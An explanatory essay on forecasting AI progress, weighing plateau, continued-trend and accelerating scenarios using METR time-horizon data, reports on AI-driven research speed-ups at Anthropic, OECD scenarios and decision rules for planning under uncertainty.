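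The sigmoid failed that test within weeks. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. By METR's original readings, the longest horizon was 94 minutes in June 2025, set by o3, and 109 minutes in July, set by Grok 4, so the ceiling must have been about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had already measured 289 minutes in December 2025. That wasn't conclusive, because the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and METR (2026) said it had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But on 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

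METR measured Opus 4.6 on its enlarged task suite, which gives somewhat higher readings. Among models near the frontier, GPT-5's reading rose the most, by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% would put it at 310 minutes, still below the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, which was 318 minutes (5.3 hours). Cotra gives more direct evidence. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A model limited to tasks of three or five hours couldn't have done that.

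The two-part model predicted a later plateau, so it needs a separate test, though this one is rougher. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's first reading, it would have reached about seven hours in July 2026, when the two forecasts diverge. Under the model, base ability should have been nearly flat by then and reasoning ability about halfway up its curve, so the final ceiling would be around 14 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September. Even if METR's human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, the largest consistent error that ErnestScribbler considered, Astra's horizon would still be 17 hours, above that ceiling.

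Ge and colleagues also said that growth might be linear, with the horizon increasing by the same number of hours each year. A straight line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 would have reached about nine hours by September, which is also well short of Astra's horizon.

These failures don't refute Ge and colleagues' main point, which was that the exponential forecasts are fragile. They said they weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast of their own. Their point has some support from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which fits four different curves to METR's results, including one with a ceiling, and finds that the data do little to separate them. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a sigmoid. But forecasts of a plateau are fragile too. If a few new models can multiply the estimated ceiling several times over, a fitted ceiling is no basis for assuming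 a plateau. Ge and colleagues go further than their evidence when they say flatly, in their paper's title, that capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

### Diminishing returns to scale

A different argument for a plateau starts from what each improvement costs. Developers who train a language model keep track of its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. Loss falls as training compute grows, but only slowly. Suppose it follows this rule:

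loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With a scaling exponent of 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times as much. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the loss falls by only 29% in three years and takes six years to halve.

If methods don't improve, each further 11% reduction in loss costs ten times as much as the last. A company that pays $100 million for one such reduction has to pay $1 billion for the next and $10 billion for the one after that. Sooner or later it will decide that the next reduction isn't worth the price, and progress from scale will stop. This is hard to dispute as a claim about loss.

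But people don't use AI models to get a low loss. They use them to get work done, and most work takes many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that a tiny improvement on each step can make a very large difference to a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task, then it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. The length of task it completes with probability s is therefore

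H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the two models would score less than one percentage point apart.

The formula also gives the accuracy a model needs each time its tasks double in length.

| Length of task completed half the time | Accuracy needed per step | Increase in accuracy |
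|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50.0% | |
| 2 steps | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 4 steps | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
| 8 steps | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 points |

If each row were a year, tests made up only of short questions would show progress slowing toward a stop, while the length of tasks that the same models could complete would double every year.

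The formula is only a partial answer, though. When accuracy is already high, doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete requires halving its error rate per step. If that error rate fell as slowly as the loss does, every doubling would still take a million times more compute. The horizon has doubled about nine times since late 2023, and no developer could have increased compute a millionfold nine times over. So the errors that matter in long tasks must have fallen much faster than the loss, and the loss must be a poor guide to the length of the tasks a model can complete.

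Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest why. The researchers wanted a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so they gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, the model received one word per turn, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of this group, the 32-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

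The models became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. With more mistakes in the record, accuracy fell further. The models had learned to continue a text in the same pattern, so a text full of errors led them to make more. Larger models lasted for more turns, but errors in the record still led them to make more errors.

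Models that reasoned through the problem before answering weren't thrown off by their earlier mistakes, and they could also do far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, couldn't complete even four steps without reasoning, but R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. The largest gain in this experiment came from a new method, while diminishing returns to scale are a claim about doing more of the old one. The cost argument therefore leads to the same conclusion as the airspeed record and the two-part model, which is that each method may well stop producing gains, but progress will plateau only if nothing replaces that method in time.

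### What prominent sceptics say now

Few of the best-known critics of today's AI say that measured capability will soon stop rising. The Stanford panel had doubts about scaling, but it warned that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it", which suggests that it did not expect a plateau soon.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, makes a mostly financial case. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, points to expensive training, falling prices, unreliable models and a lack of profits. He grants that there is an argument that the models are improving, but says they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Even if he is right, capability could keep rising at its present rate. A financial collapse could still cause a plateau if it left developers unable to pay for research and training, much as the airspeed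 record stopped rising when nobody would pay for a faster plane. But the forecast would then depend on what investors do, which forecasters can't predict from curves fitted to capability.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In late November he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (新浪网, 2026, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*). His favourite evidence is that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

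LeCun may be right about the physical world, but he makes an exception for programming and mathematics. In a speech in Seoul in October, covered in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language models do very well at both because they involve predictable sequences. These are close to the skills that METR tests, so the time horizon could go on doubling for years without contradicting him. His argument gives the health ministry a reason to doubt that language models will lead to a robot that can nurse patients by 2029, but much less reason to doubt that they will be able to audit patient records, since that work consists mostly of reading, checking and writing.

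## The view that progress will speed up

Progress will plateau only if developers no longer find new methods in time, and AI has begun to help them search. Better models speed up research, which produces the next models sooner, and those models speed up research again. People who expect progress to accelerate are counting on this feedback loop. In its extreme form, called an intelligence explosion, each round takes less time than the last until AI is far more capable than any person.

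### Why feedback would bend the line

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year. Extending it for three years assumes that developers will keep improving their methods and adding compute about as fast as they do now. That assumption is reasonable while people do the research, because hiring limits how fast research can grow. Once AI does much of the research, the amount done depends on how good the AI is, so the yearly gain grows as the score rises. If the yearly gain started at 14 points and grew by a quarter each year, the score would rise 53 points in three years instead of 42. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, it would then grow about 1,600-fold instead of 340-fold.

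Feedback doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI methods makes the next doubling take twice as much work. If each doubling also lets AI get 2.2 times as much research done per month, a doubling that took six months is followed by one that takes 5.5 months, then one that takes 5.0. If AI gets only 1.5 times as much done, the next two doublings take eight months and almost eleven. More chips and staff could still keep up the pace in that case, but AI couldn't do it alone.

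Progress can also become faster without continuing to accelerate. If AI made research twice as fast and then provided no further speedup, the chart would show a steeper straight line. A forecaster who sees the line steepen knows that the old slope is too low to use for forecasts, but can't yet tell whether the line will steepen again.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until this autumn, outsiders had to rely mostly on what AI companies chose to disclose about their research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, then invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

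METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

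METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends a good deal on how METR analyses the data. Other analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR gives for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

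METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Nobody outside the two organisations can check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still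 disagree with METR.

Anthropic's public statements about its research speed were more cautious than its private ones (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), even though a company about to sell shares has a motive to look fast. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

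The measured speed-up is reasonably good evidence that progress at Anthropic has become faster. The case for continuing acceleration depends on the 80% figure, which deserves much less weight.

### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version of the assessment, calculates that to produce twice the progress, researchers using AI must be working at least four times as fast, and perhaps ten times.

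The calculation starts from effective compute. Because this is the product of training compute and better methods, the growth rates of the two add:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth from better methods

On Aschenbrenner's figures, training compute and better methods each contribute half an order of magnitude of growth a year. If compute keeps growing at that pace, methods must contribute one and a half orders of magnitude a year, three times as much as before, to double the total from one to two. If methods had originally contributed two-thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

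Researchers find better methods by thinking of ideas and testing them, and the tests need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, using a standard formula from economics:

speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments continues on its past trend, labour has to increase fourfold to double the speed of progress and ninefold to triple it.

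Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, steady hiring and growing compute made up for this. Hiring hasn't sped up to match the new pace, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain it. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, AI may need to speed up researchers about tenfold, though the figure could be substantially higher or lower. That would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because they would get in one another's way.

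Anthropic's staff informally report working about twelve times as fast, which is consistent with the calculation but only weak evidence for it, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. In 2025, people had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points.

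The amount of code is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) worked out that coding agents alone must then have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, "more than double" leaves a wide gap below ten. In April, the author of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. (Mythos is a family of Anthropic models larger than its Opus models.)

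Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That conclusion holds only if the feedback keeps getting stronger, and the figure of ten describes only what has already happened.

### The move to 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the forecasting group AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see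 a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They combined METR's two figures, a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI, into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the scenario of runaway progress for which the group is best known. Less than three months before, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then estimated the new date in several ways.

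| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming an explosion driven by software alone | some time in 2027 |
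| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on the same year of progress at Anthropic or on what its staff say about it. The table does show that an early date doesn't require much feedback. Several of the methods leave out any further speed-up from automation and still give 2027 or 2028, because the recent trend is so steep.

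The earliest date, February 2027, comes from discarding every simulation run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, AI sped up research unusually early, so it isn't surprising that progress continues quickly. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They couldn't determine why their model had been wrong.

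A forecaster whose model gave the speed-up a 4% chance should also ask whether it really happened. Going from 4% to even odds takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's estimate isn't that strong by itself, because its main grounds are unpublished and METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3. It has some support from the document describing Claude Opus 5.5, which had already given an estimate of at least 1.5 in late September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The 4% may also have been too low, as Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year seems to have been. Still, the move to 2027 depends on METR's estimate being sound.

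### Whether the acceleration is general, and whether it will last

If AI were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, something similar should be happening at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, found no sign of this in the figures that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown enormously since July, and each contributor was changing about eight times as much code. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

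*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. OpenAI said that humans are still central to the work. It had cautioned in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity.

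The flat number of experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because experiments need compute, and researchers who think and code faster may run better experiments rather than more of them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, well within the health ministry's three years.

Anthropic's progress may instead have sped up because the company got the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI did, which wouldn't require any help from AI. nostalgebraist, writing on a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that the field's acceleration that year came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. The slope of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration.

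This explanation fits the public data well and would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. If it is right, forecasters should extend a steeper straight line and expect no further bend. METR's main evidence against it would be its reasons for the 80% figure, but Anthropic removed those reasons.

Part of the gain may also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz concedes that, based only on released models, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Unreleased models rule out that simple version because they continue along the steeper line, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one also fits quite well. In that case, the estimate of 1.9 would overstate the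 lasting speedup because it would include part of a one-time gain.

AI apparently didn't cause the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying it could confidently attribute to human research the gains it had identified in the first Mythos model, but notes that Anthropic wouldn't publish the details. This doesn't contradict METR, whose 80% refers to the pace in October, not to how it began. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double. That would mean the slope is still getting steeper, as the feedback view predicts, but the graph has too few points and too much noise to show it.

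### Compute for experiments and harder ideas

Cotra's formula assumes that faster researchers can partly make up for limited compute. If they can't, the feedback soon stops. In a project that spends 40% of its time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers would speed up the work only 2.5 times, because the experiments would take just as long.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Progress therefore can't be strictly limited to the pace of its scarcest input, as some economists have suggested it is, although compute could still become the limit later.

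Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the assumption about compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate matter. Tadepalli uses a formula close to Cotra's:

speed of finding methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

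If research compute stays on its old path, tripling the speed of progress takes 7.4 times as much labour. If compute rises in proportion to labour, tripling both is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of their joint effect, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

This matters for the next three years because a company has to buy the extra compute. If Tadepalli is right, AI can improve itself only as fast as its developers can pay for the experiments, and Davidson's reply is much weaker. But Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't see how much research compute the company actually added.

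The writer Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is too weak even without this problem. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. This is the case in the earlier example where each doubling takes longer than the last. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's later report makes that claim harder to maintain. The point about harder ideas still stands, and Cotra's calculation includes it.

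Davidson separates the feedback into three links: better AI adds research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR's report, he considers the first link much stronger than he had thought, the second stronger, though a shortage of compute could still weaken it, and the third a little stronger. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration also have some reason to think the feedback is stronger. If research effort grew less than METR believes and progress still sped up, each unit of effort must have produced more than expected.

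Davidson nevertheless thinks that an intelligence explosion "could go either way", a less bullish view than the AI Futures Project's. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. Progress at Anthropic has become faster, but one year of data from one company can't show that it will keep accelerating. Even a modest chance of an explosion matters to a forecaster, though, because an explosion would make any three-year extrapolation useless.

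Progress could also exceed the current trend without an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated after that. If full automation came at the end of 2027, the models of late 2029 would be ahead of today's by five to seven years of progress at the old pace, instead of three.

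## The view that no single path should be assumed, and what caution requires

Several bodies that advise governments decline to choose between forecasts that AI progress will continue on trend, plateau or accelerate explosively, though each forecast would call for different rules. They think the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out, so a sensible plan has to work reasonably well under all three.

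### The OECD's four scenarios

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries, published a detailed version of this view in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI could develop, based on evidence up to October 2025 and interviews with nine specialists in computing and robotics.

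If progress stalls, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. It quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it still invents facts, loses track of longer work and needs detailed instructions. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined computer tasks that take hours or days, and people review its important decisions. If progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person about a month, if the work is entirely digital. People set its goals and limits, and it learns on the job to some extent. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental work and can revise its plans when circumstances change, though most robots still lag behind people.

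Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. These examples show that technologies can follow any of the four paths, but not how often each path occurs.

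To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues projected METR's time horizon for software tasks out to mid-2030. They started from the 137 minutes originally measured for GPT-5 and assumed the horizon would double every seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption | Horizon in mid-2030 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1.2 |
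| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | 14 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month | Over 18 |

The days and months in the third column measure round-the-clock work, as do the weeks in Ho and colleagues' forecast, so 24 days equals more than three months of work for a person with a full-time job. The curves are only illustrations. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that a 30% speed-up would bring the fourth scenario forward to 2027, while a 3% speed-up would delay it to 2034.

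They consider all four scenarios plausible because they found serious arguments for and against each. Progress could stall if larger models stopped improving much, if reasoning skills failed to spread beyond mathematics and coding, or if investors pulled out. But researchers have steadily found better methods since 2012, and even disappointing methods usually bring some improvement. AI that writes code could speed up research, though a shortage of computing power could cancel out the gain. The specialists mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the slowing or continuing scenario, but all of them thought a much wider range was possible, and they had little confidence in their predictions.

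Calling a scenario "plausible", though, means only that nobody can exclude it. Hobbs and colleagues declined to give probabilities, so anyone who treats the four scenarios as equally likely is adding their own forecast.

### What has happened since October 2025

The stalled scenario has already failed for software tasks. In that scenario, the time horizon would rise to about four and a half hours and stay there until 2030, but by March Cotra had reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's enlarged task suite gives higher estimates, so the equivalent ceiling is about seven hours, which is still within Opus 4.6's wide uncertainty interval. GPT-6 Astra is much stronger evidence against the scenario, because its horizon of about 40 hours is well above that ceiling even if METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans are much too high.

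Astra is also ahead of the other three curves. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours on the enlarged suite in August 2025, the slowing, continuing and accelerating curves reach only about 11, 13 and 14 hours by September 2026. All three start with a doubling time of seven months, about twice the recent doubling time. The OECD's figures are now too low to use as the limits of a plan, though this doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating until 2030.

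AI could still advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, as Hobbs and colleagues themselves point out. For the health ministry, that plateau would still mean software that can do at least a week of work, rather than half a day.

Other parts of the stalled scenario still describe today's models fairly well, especially their need for clear instructions and human review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

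Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variations on their scenarios, one of which could matter a great deal to the ministry. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues in most respects, but models still fail at tasks that require them to learn something lasting as they work. A month-long audit of patient records is probably such a task. An auditor learns in the first week how each department abbreviates its diagnoses, and still needs to know this in the fourth week. A model could have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and still be bad at such an audit.

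### Planning without a single forecast

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, adopts the OECD's scenarios and finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely. It says governments could either underestimate abilities that emerge quickly or overreact to technical advances that never become useful in practice. To avoid both mistakes, it recommends planning for several scenarios at once.

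That report also shows how quickly a single forecast can go out of date. Its forecast, based on extending the seven-month trend, was that by 2027 or 2028 models would complete software tasks lasting hours with 80% reliability. If Astra's 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon, as in the earlier example of METR's curve, then its 80% horizon is already about ten hours.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. One of its working assumptions is that AI progress won't plateau at a "human ceiling", the level of the most capable people. Shah and colleagues saw no fundamental barrier there. They left open when AGI would arrive, though they considered 2030 plausible, and they wanted safety measures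 that developers could introduce quickly if necessary.

DeepMind's assumption that AI won't stop at human level is easier to defend as a basis for preparation than as a prediction. If AI stops there, DeepMind will have spent some research time on a problem that never arose. But if AI goes further and nobody has prepared, people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

### Caution as a smaller forecast

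People who call for caution about AI forecasts can mean opposite things. Statisticians usually mean forecasting less change than the recent trend implies, whereas safety planners mean preparing for more change than they expect. An official who confuses the two may write rules that assume progress will plateau and believe this is cautious.

The statistician's usual tool is a damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced in 1985 in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. It extends a trend but makes it weaker each year:

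forecast after h years = today's level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × last year's growth

The damping factor φ is usually between 0 and 1. At 1 the forecast is a straight line, and at 0 it is a plateau that starts today. Since time horizons grow exponentially, the forecaster measures growth in doublings.

At METR's latest rate, the horizon doubles 3.33 times a year, or ten times in three years. With a damping factor of 0.8, each year brings 0.8 times as many doublings as the year before, so the next three years bring 2.67, 2.13 and 1.71, or about 6.5 in total. The horizon then becomes about 90 times as long instead of 1,024 times. The table shows results for other damping factors, starting from a horizon of one working week.

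| Damping factor | Doublings in three years | Growth | Horizon in late 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 times | 20 working years |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 91 times | 1.8 working years |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 35 times | 35 weeks |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 times | 7.5 weeks |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 times | 4.2 weeks |
| 0 | 0 | none | 1 week |

A damped trend does level off eventually, but with a damping factor of 0.8, the horizon would first double about 13 more times, to roughly 10,000 times its current length.

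Forecasters have good reasons to damp a trend, which means assuming that it will gradually flatten. A slope measured over a short period is partly luck, and people are most eager to extrapolate a trend when it has recently been steep. In forecasting competitions covering thousands of business and economic series, forecasts with damped trends have usually been more accurate than those that extended the trend in a straight line.

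J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe argue in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2015) that, as a general rule, forecasts should be conservative, meaning consistent with everything known about the present and the past. They recommend damping a trend when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. The fast trend in AI began in September 2024, so a three-year forecast meets that condition.

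A conservative forecast in Armstrong's sense would still predict growth rather than a plateau. It would rest on what is known about the past, which includes seven years of growth, and so would move from the recent doubling time towards the long-run one of seven months. A factor of 0.7 gives almost exactly that result. The horizon would stay below a month of work only if growth fell by about 60% every year, and so far growth has sped up. However, the data don't support any particular factor below 1. A forecaster who chooses 0.8 is relying on experience with other trends. That seems reasonable, but the experience may not apply to AI.

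### Caution as preparing for the costlier mistake

The second kind of caution starts from what each mistake would cost. Weather forecasters explain it with a fruit grower who has to decide whether to heat an orchard overnight. Heating costs C whether or not there is a frost. If the grower doesn't heat and a frost comes, the crop is lost, which costs L. When the probability of frost is p, the average cost of not heating is p × L, so heating is worthwhile if

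p > C / L

The ministry can use the same decision rule. Suppose a second set of rules, for software that works alone for a month, would cost €1 million to write. If such software arrived and the ministry had no rules for it, the harm would be €10 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of that much progress is above 10%. The officials would need to be more than 90% sure of a plateau to plan for nothing else.

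Nobody has good evidence for that much confidence. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gave a 30% chance that the seven-year trend would end within three years. Even if the trend could end only in an immediate plateau, the average cost of not preparing would be €7 million. On the shorter count, which gave a 57% chance of a change, it would still be €4.3 million. The true figures are probably higher, because the trend could end by speeding up, or after models had already learned to do month-long work.

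Under this rule, a small disagreement about probabilities can also change the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. If being unprepared would cost a government ten times as much as preparing, it should prepare only if the chance of such a jump is above 10%. It should therefore prepare if it accepts the experts' median but not if it accepts the superforecasters'.

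The result depends on how accurate the estimates of C and L are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that anyone can justify a favourite precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its researchers checked and revised the text.) They add that premature regulation does harm that is easy to overlook, such as driving small companies out of the market or discouraging useful research. If the ministry's second set of rules kept good software out of hospitals, raising its full cost to €5 million, the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%.

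Preparations can also fail. If the new rules would prevent only half the harm, the original threshold doubles to 20%. The harm may also come later than the trend in capability suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often takes three to five more years to reach widespread use. L over the next three years could therefore be well below €10 million.

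### Decisions that lose money if progress stops

For some decisions, assuming that progress will continue is the costlier mistake. Suppose a hospital could borrow €10 million to replace its records department with software that doesn't exist yet. If the software arrives, the hospital gains €2.5 million after repaying the loan. If progress stops first, it loses the whole €10 million. With a possible loss S and a possible gain G, the gamble is worthwhile on average only if

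p > S / (S + G)

Here that is 10 / 12.5, or 80%. So if everyone agrees that the chance of sufficient progress is 70%, the ministry should write its second set of rules, but the hospital should turn down the loan. The hospital needs much more confidence in the forecast than the ministry does, because it stands to lose four times as much as it can gain. AI companies that borrow to build data centres face the same kind of calculation.

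Career choices can work this way too. A student who gives up a nursing degree to supervise automated auditors gains only if hospitals adopt the auditors. If there is a plateau, the student has neither the job nor the degree. Taking a year's leave instead would greatly reduce the possible loss, so the student could justify the move with much less confidence that hospitals will adopt them.

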